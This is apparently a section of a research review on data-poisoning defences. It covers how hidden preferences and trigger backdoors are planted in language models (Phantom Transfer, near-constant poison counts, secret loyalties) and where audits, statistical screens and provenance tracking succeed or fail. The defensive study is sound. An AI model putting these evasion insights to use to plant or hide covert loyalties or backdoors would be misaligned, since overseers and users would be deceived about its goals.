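A defender can also start from a trait, such as flattery, and estimate how strongly the data would push a model towards it, as Chen, Arditi and colleagues do in *Persona Vectors* (2025). They find the direction in a model's internal activations that separates answers showing the trait from answers that don't. For each training record, they then measure how much further along that direction the record's answer lies than the model's own answer to the same prompt.

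The same score can be used to test a whole dataset and to filter its records. The average score predicts how far training on the dataset will shift the trait, and the individual scores rank the records. As with other weak signals, the average can be much more reliable than the ranking.

The defender has to choose the trait in advance. This is reasonable for general faults such as flattery, but an attacker could pick any country, company or politician as a target.

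One of the Phantom Transfer experiments gives another reason for caution. Draganov and colleagues computed a similar direction by comparing a model's activations on 500 prompts with and without the hidden preference, then pushed a teacher's activations along this direction while it wrote 10,000 answers. The answers expressed the preference openly. For example, one explained a zoo visit as a chance to admire God's creation. Yet students trained on this data named the target, or something closely related to it, in at most 26% of answers, and usually in fewer than 20%.

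Draganov and colleagues call this result confusing. A screen based on such a direction would probably rate the openly religious answers as more dangerous than the disguised ones, even though the disguised ones changed the students far more. The researchers didn't test such a screen, and other ways of computing the direction might work better.

### Auditing the trained models

The hidden preference is much easier to see in a trained model than in the data. A defender who already suspected a preference for Catholicism could train a student model on the data and ask it for its favourite religion. Draganov and colleagues also tested what an auditor could find without knowing what to ask.

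In their simplest audit, they asked the model four questions, including "What's your favorite thing?" and "Who or what is your loyalty towards?" GPT-5 then read the answers and judged whether something was off. For the pro-Reagan attack, it flagged all four students in every evaluation, but it also flagged an unpoisoned model in 30% of evaluations.

If one model in ten is poisoned and the audit catches all of them, a 30% false positive rate means that only about 27% of the alarms come from poisoned models. The 30% comes from repeated evaluations of a single clean model, the control, so it doesn't show how much clean models vary. If they all behaved like the control, repeating the audit on the same model and counting the alarms would help. The 30% estimate is also imprecise. In the later experiment with backdoors, the same questions set off the alarm for an unpoisoned model only 10% of the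 time.

Even when the audit was right that something was wrong, it often couldn't say what:

| Student | "Something is off" | Judge identified steering | Judge mentioned Reagan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 10% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Control | 30% | 0% | 0% |

The students' high alarm rate may therefore reflect some other change in their answers. All four had learned to answer very briefly, and the control is described only as an unpoisoned Gemma 3 model. A control trained on clean short answers would show how much of the 100% alarm rate comes from the poison.

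In a second audit, the auditor writes the opening words of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and lets the model continue. This requires more control than OpenAI allows over its models, so the audit covered only two student models. The judge raised an alarm in 60% of evaluations for Gemma 3 and 100% for OLMo 2, compared with 40% for the control.

The third audit used Petri, in which one language model questions the suspect model at length and another scores the conversation from 0 to 10. When scored on whether anything needs attention, the poisoned models got between 6.2 and 7.8 and the control got 6.4. A custom version of Petri, instructed to look for favouritism, didn't clearly separate the poisoned models from the control either.

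Backdoored models were harder to detect, because ordinary questions don't contain the trigger. Direct questioning raised an alarm in 80% of evaluations for Gemma 3, but in only 20% for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 mini and none for OLMo 2, compared with 10% for the control. The judge never identified a backdoor or mentioned the trigger (Reagan) or the target (Catholicism).

### Poison count and poison fraction

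Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that researchers have used "stealthy" both for poison that is hard to detect and for poison that makes up a small share of the data. The two meanings need to be kept separate, because the poison in Phantom Transfer is hard to detect even when it makes up the entire dataset.

The opposite case appears in Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Some of the training documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish, so that a successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

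The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but didn't work with 100. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records made little difference to the number of poisoned records the attack needed.

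In Phantom Transfer, the percentage of poisoned records mattered, rather than their number. Draganov and colleagues found that the effect was as strong with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both of which are 40% poisoned. *Insider Training*, an earlier preprint by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, also reported stronger effects at higher percentages. But the dataset always had 10,000 records, so the number and the percentage rose together, and the result can't show which one matters.

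Whether more data helps a defender depends on whether the attacker needs a fixed number or a fixed fraction of poisoned records. A test based on the average score depends on kδ/√n, where k is the number of poisoned records, δ is the shift in each one's score, and n is the size of the dataset. The table shows how many standard errors the average moves in each case if δ is 2 standard deviations.

| Records in dataset | 250 poisoned | 2.5% poisoned |
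| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.05 | 500 |

If the number of poisoned records stays fixed as the dataset grows, the evidence in the average disappears, although the backdoor works as well as before. The evidence keeps growing if the poisoned fraction stays fixed instead, at least if the clean reference is good enough for the defender to trust such small differences.

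Tests that look for unusually high scores lose much less power as the dataset grows. With 250 poisoned records, the detection boundary in the rare-and-weak model is a shift of about 1.7 in a dataset of a million records and about 2.7 in a dataset of a hundred million, an increase of only about 60%.

The gibberish documents would probably be well above that boundary. Each contains several hundred randomly chosen words or word fragments, which a filter for improbable text should flag. Souly and colleagues studied how much poison an attack needs and left data filtering to later work, so their result doesn't show that 250 ordinary-looking documents would be enough. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that normally follows. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor that switched the model's language.

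The evidence for the percentage rule in Phantom Transfer is weaker. It comes from one student model and one target, and covers only a doubling of the dataset, whereas Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data by a factor of 20 or more. The attacks also differ, because a trigger hardly ever appears in clean data, so clean records do little to train the model out of its response to the trigger. A general preference affects answers to ordinary questions, and every clean answer to such a question may pull the model back towards its normal behaviour. That would explain why clean data dilutes the preference but not the trigger response, but neither group tested this explanation.

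## What can be done with an alarm that names no record

A defender may have strong evidence that a dataset is poisoned without being able to find the poisoned records. The simplest response is to reject the whole dataset. The other options are to narrow the search to part of the data, to train in a way that tolerates some poison, or to train as usual and repair the model afterwards.

### Rejecting the dataset

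Rejecting the whole dataset requires no further information about the poison, but it also discards the clean records. In the earlier example of 50,000 pictures, 95% of those discarded would be clean. The defender then has to pay for a replacement, which may come from the same websites or vendors.

Whether to reject a dataset on every alarm depends on how often alarms are false. In the earlier example of a test with 90% power and a 5% false positive rate, only about 15% of alarms come from poisoned datasets. The defender would reject 5.5 clean datasets for every poisoned one, which is worthwhile only if missing an attack does more than 5.5 times as much harm as rejecting a clean dataset.

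The defender can also move the threshold. Let π be the share of datasets that are poisoned, R the cost of a missed attack divided by the cost of rejecting a clean dataset, and μ the number of standard errors by which poison would move the average score. The expected cost is lowest with a threshold of

μ/2 + (1/μ) × ln((1 − π)/(πR)).

The table shows the resulting error rates when π is 1%.

| R | Clean datasets rejected, μ = 5.6 | Poisoned datasets missed, μ = 5.6 | Clean datasets rejected, μ = 2 | Poisoned datasets missed, μ = 2 |
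| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.07% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 16% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.07% | 56% | 1.6% |

If the poison would move the average by 5.6 standard errors, both error rates stay below 1% for all three values of R. If it would move the average by only 2 standard errors, the outcome depends largely on R, and a defender who considers a missed attack a thousand times worse than a false alarm should reject more than half of all clean datasets. In practice, the defender has to guess π and R, and also μ when the attack is unknown.

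If a second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, a second alarm raises the probability of poison from 15% to 77%. But a new camera could set off both tests, so their errors may not be independent. Automatic rejection also lets an attacker do damage by adding harmless but unusual records until the defender throws away good data.

### Searching by source

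Suppose the 50,000 pictures come from 16 sources of equal size, and 2,500 weakly poisoned pictures raise the average score by 5.6 standard errors. To search by bisection, the defender splits the sources into two groups of eight, tests each group, and keeps splitting and testing any group that raises an alarm.

The size of the alarm is kδ/√n, as before, where k is the number of poisoned records and n is the number tested. If one source supplied all the poison, halving the data and keeping the half that contains that source leaves k unchanged and halves n, which multiplies the alarm by √2. If the poison is spread evenly, each halving also halves k, which divides the alarm by √2.

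| Records in each part | Alarm if one source holds all the poison | Alarm if the poison is spread evenly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 25,000 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| 12,500 | 11.2 | 2.8 |
| 6,250 | 15.8 | 2.0 |
| 3,125 | 22.4 | 1.4 |

When one source holds all the poison, the search easily finds that source. It still can't identify the individual poisoned pictures, because each one's score is only half a standard deviation too high. But deleting the source removes all 2,500 poisoned pictures, along with 625 clean ones.

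When the poison is spread evenly, the alarm fades before the search reaches a single source, and it fades sooner if the defender corrects for repeated tests. Testing both halves at each of four halvings takes eight tests, so keeping the total false positive rate at 5% means allowing each test about 0.6%. That raises the threshold from 1.645 standard errors to 2.5, and the alarm's expected strength falls below the new threshold at the third halving.

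Without this correction, a search can appear to find poison in a clean dataset. Whenever the data is split, one half scores higher by chance. If a clean dataset raises a false alarm of 2 standard errors, its higher half will on average also be about 2 standard errors above normal, and so will the higher half of that half. A defender who keeps following the higher half will end up blaming a clean source.

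Comparing the two halves with each other avoids this problem. In the example, the difference between them is 5.6 standard errors if one source holds all the poison and about zero if the poison is spread evenly. The comparison also cancels any error in the clean reference that affects both halves equally, but harmless differences between the sources, such as different cameras, remain.

Group testing uses overlapping groups instead of successive halves. The defender numbers the 16 sources from 0 to 15 in binary and forms four groups, one for each binary digit, containing the sources that have a 1 in that position. If only source 5 (0101) is poisoned, the alarm goes off for the second and fourth groups, and this pattern identifies the source. But if sources 5 and 10 (1010) are both poisoned, the alarm goes off for all four groups, just as it would for source 15 alone. Schemes that can identify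 several poisoned sources need more groups.

Group testing works well with the checksums described earlier, because one altered record changes the hash of a group of any size. But adding clean data to a group weakens a statistical alarm. Grouping also saves no work here, because once every picture has a score, the defender can average the scores for each of the 16 sources directly, with a threshold of 2.7 standard errors to allow for 16 tests. If four sources share the poison equally, each has an expected alarm of 5.6 standard errors, and the defender will almost certainly find them all. If eight share it, the defender will find about half of them. If all 16 share it, one or two will probably exceed the threshold by luck, and removing them will leave about 90% of the poison.

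### Keeping records of where data came from

These searches depend on knowing where each record came from. A defender who doesn't know can only split the data at random or by some visible property, such as class. A random split puts about half the poison in each half, even if a single vendor supplied all of it, so the alarm weakens as it would if the poison had been spread evenly. Provenance records let the defender split the data by source, which keeps one vendor's poison together.

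Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes keeping such records for AI companies' training data. Forethought, a research organisation, is mainly concerned with secret loyalties, where a poisoned model covertly advances the interests of a person or group. Under the note's "Plan A", a company would take three measures:

- prevent anyone from replacing a widely deployed model with one that has different weights or a different prompt
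- audit the trained model, both by testing its behaviour and by examining its internals
- track all the data that goes into training in a tamper-proof way

The tracking is meant to stop an attacker from inserting unrecorded data. The company could filter the recorded data before training, or save it for audits after training. "Plan B" leaves out the tracking, and Forethought expects that plan to be insufficient in the end. The note describes itself as rough and reports no experiments.

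If a company saved its training data, an auditor who found something wrong with a model could go back and compare the sources. The log would only have to be right about where each record came from, so the auditor could make this comparison even if the records were already poisoned when the company logged them, which is when checksums fail to reveal poisoning.

An attacker can still spread the poison over many accounts, or insert it through a source that also supplies a lot of good data. If 2,500 accounts contribute one poisoned picture each, searching by account is no better than searching by record. The defender would have to group the accounts by something the attacker's accounts share, such as their creation date.

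Data that a model generates during its own training poses another difficulty. Forethought suggests that an attacker with access to the partly trained model could use it to create poisoned data that looks innocent, perhaps with an improved form of subliminal learning. Forethought recommends using data generated midway through training only if the company has tracked and vetted its origin.

### Tracing a known misbehaviour

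A search based on scores fails if the poison doesn't affect the score. A defender who has seen the model misbehave can instead look for the records that cause the misbehaviour.

Removing one record and retraining usually reveals nothing, because the remaining poisoned records keep the backdoor working. When Lin and colleagues planted 50 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, the attack still worked after they removed a random half of the dataset. They also tried influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a record without retraining. In a test with 20 poisoned pictures, only two were among the 190 pictures ranked highest by this method.

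Their own method trains models on many random subsets:

1. Choose a probability from a short list, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and include each record in the subset with that probability.
2. Train a model on the subset and measure how strongly it shows the misbehaviour. For the road signs, this could be the probability it gives to "speed limit" for a patched stop sign.
3. Repeat this for hundreds or thousands of subsets.
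4. Use a regression to predict the strength of the misbehaviour from which records were in the subset. The method, called LASSO, penalises large coefficients, which sets most of them to exactly zero.
5. Give each record a dummy variable that is drawn at random in the same way but has no effect on training. Keep a record only if its coefficient exceeds its dummy's by more than any dummy's coefficient exceeds its record's.

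Each coefficient estimates, up to a known scaling factor, the record's average marginal effect,

E[U(S with the record) − U(S without it)],

where U(S) is the strength of the misbehaviour after training on a subset S. Averaging over subsets of different sizes matters because a record's effect may appear only when few of the other poisoned records are present.

If only k of N records have an effect, the number of models needed grows as k × log N, so a larger dataset requires only slightly more models. The same method works on whole sources, with each one either included or left out. In the table, "fine-tuned" means that each model started from the one trained on the full dataset.

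| Data | Poisoned items | Models trained (approx.) | Precision | Poisoned items found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 50 of 50,000 pictures | 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 50 of 50,000 pictures | 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 20 of 49,970 pictures | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| Handwritten digits, from scratch | 10 of 3,578 writers | 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
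| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 5 of 5,025 web sources | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Book reviews, fine-tuned | 11 of 1,000 groups of reviewers | 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The lists are very accurate but incomplete. The records on them could serve as the verified examples that SAGE needs in order to look for more.

Training the models takes the most time. Each CIFAR-10 model took 108.5 seconds to train from scratch and 7.9 seconds with fine-tuning. Training the models one after another would take about 16 days for the first row of the table and about 41 hours for the second. The defender can reuse the same models to investigate other misbehaviour, but training thousands of copies of a large language model would be prohibitively expensive. Lin and colleagues also decided how many models to train using the true number of poisoned items, which a real defender wouldn't know.

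Knowing the sources reduces the computation needed here too. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues grouped about 307,000 book reviewers by when they had posted their first review. The 15 poisoned reviewers were all in two of the 308 groups. The researchers left out whole groups at random, and then individual reviewers within the remaining groups. With 1,588 models, they found 60% of the poisoned reviewers with almost no false positives, but found none when they used the same number of models without grouping.

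The method needs a misbehaviour to explain, and most global tests don't provide one. An alarm from a two-sample test, for example, shows only that the data differs from the reference. The language-model audit described earlier is more useful because it reports a task and a repeated phrase. In principle, U(S) could be the share of answers that contain the phrase. In most of the poisoning experiments, the method was used to explain individual mispredictions, but in one, on a small set of handwritten digits, U(S) was the attack's success rate over a whole set of poisoned test pictures.

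The method also finds only the records that caused the misbehaviour it is given. When Lin and colleagues put three different attacks in the same dataset, it identified the poison from whichever attack had caused the misprediction. A defender who removes those records could still have working backdoors from the other two attacks.

### Training that tolerates some poison

A defender who can't find the poison can still limit how much any small group of records affects the model. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by splitting the training set into separate parts. A hash of each record's content determines which part the record goes into, so adding or removing one record never moves the others. The defender trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every new input.

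Adding or deleting one training record affects only one part and can therefore change only one vote. If that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. The result is therefore guaranteed to stay the same for any number of insertions and deletions up to

⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up)/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. (The exact formula subtracts one from the gap if the runner-up would win a tie.) Suppose 33 of 50 models classify a picture as a stop sign and 12 as a speed-limit sign. No set of ten insertions and deletions can change the result, however the attacker chooses them.

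The guarantee also applies when the defender has trained on poisoned data. If that data differs from the clean data by at most ten insertions and deletions, training on the clean data would have given the same answer. The defender doesn't need to know which records are poisoned, or even whether any are.

The guarantee also applies to backdoors, but it covers only the effect of the poisoned data. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this protects the defender only if the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

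This method can tolerate only a small number of poisoned records. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, half of the test pictures were both classified correctly and certified against nine insertions or deletions. Altering a record counts as one deletion and one insertion, so this covers only four altered pictures out of 50,000. Overall accuracy fell from 70.2% with 50 models to 55.7% with 250, each trained on only about 200 pictures, and the certificate shrank to five insertions or deletions. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from few examples, and on them Levine and Feizi certified half of the test pictures against 509 insertions or deletions, with 93.4% accuracy.

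The certificate can never exceed half the number of models. To guarantee anything against 2,500 altered pictures, a defender would need at least 10,000 models, each trained on about five pictures. The defender also can't tell from the alarm how many poisoned records to tolerate. An alarm of 5.6 standard errors means kδ is about 1,250, which could come from 2,500 records with a shift of 0.5 or 625 records with a shift of 2.

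Much stronger certificates are possible if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can learn from all the pictures without their labels and only the labels need to be split. This raised the CIFAR-10 certificate to 392 changed labels, with 89% accuracy.

The basic certificate assumes that one changed label is enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changes each model can withstand and combines the results. On CIFAR-10, this method with 10 models certified up to 26.5% more label changes than the basic certificate with 1,000 models. The paper's main results are for idealised neural networks with infinitely wide layers.

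Estimates of the computing resources required differ. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) warns that a defender may have to train and store thousands of models and run all of them for every prediction. Wang and Feizi reduced the training time by using smaller models. On a low-resolution version of ImageNet, training 16 small models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model, but classifying 50,000 pictures took 78 seconds instead of 14. With 16 models, the certificate can cover at most eight insertions or deletions among 1.28 million pictures.

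Provenance records could make the guarantee more useful. If the defender puts all of a source's records in the same part, a poisoned source can change only one vote, no matter how many poisoned records it contains. With one model for each of 16 sources, a vote of 12 to 3 would be safe against any four poisoned sources. But the models might be poor if each source photographed only a few kinds of sign. A variant called Temporal Aggregation groups data by when it was collected, and guarantees robustness against attacks that start late enough or are short enough.

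### Repairing the model afterwards

The defender can also train on the suspect data and then try to remove any backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that further training on a small amount of trusted data can remove many backdoors from image classifiers with little loss of accuracy. The Alignment Project still lists as an open question whether further training can remove backdoors. Forethought suggests an experiment for language models in which the defender plants ten backdoors with known triggers and then trains the model to ignore those triggers, in the hope that it will also stop responding to the attacker's unknown trigger.

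The defender can also leave the model as it is and block inputs that contain the trigger. This works for a fixed word, but Kaneko points out that if the trigger is a general rule, the attacker can keep producing new inputs that satisfy it. The defender would have to learn the rule from examples of triggered inputs, which a global alarm doesn't supply.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some simple prediction tasks, a defender can remove any backdoor without first detecting it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any.

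The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each of the three computations has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is right more than half the time. The user repeats this with other values of u and takes the most common answer. This works even if the program always gives the wrong answer when it adds x and y directly.

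Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models that predict a number, when the true values are close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe prediction for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x*. Each point, taken alone, has the same distribution as ordinary inputs. The defender runs the model on both points, extends the straight line through the two predictions to x*, repeats this several times and takes the median. The defender never runs the model on x* itself, so a backdoor there has no effect. The random points seldom land on other backdoored inputs, because the model is accurate on most inputs.

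This differs from randomised smoothing, an existing defence that takes a vote over inputs close to x*. An attacker can defeat smoothing by making the model give the wrong answer for all of those inputs.

The corrected predictions are guaranteed to be essentially the same as those of a clean model chosen independently of the suspect one, even if no efficient test can detect the backdoor. The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can easily check with some clean examples. The defender also has to assume that the true values are close to a linear function.

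Extending the line also magnifies the model's errors. With 100 input variables, the basic method guarantees an error of at most 1 only if the model is usually accurate to within 0.0005. An improved version magnifies errors less if the true values contain only harmless random noise.

Goldwasser and colleagues give similar methods for polynomials, and for yes-or-no inputs when the answer depends on only a few of them or follows a shallow decision tree. For yes-or-no inputs, the defender uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then sets a new model's weights using fresh examples, which must be clean.

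In all these settings, the defender has to know how the inputs are distributed, and the proofs mostly assume that they are uniform. The repair must also take fewer resources than training a new model on clean data, since a defender with enough resources to do that wouldn't need the suspect model. Road-sign photographs don't fit any of these settings, because nobody has a simple formula for the distribution of photographs or for how the correct label depends on the pixels.
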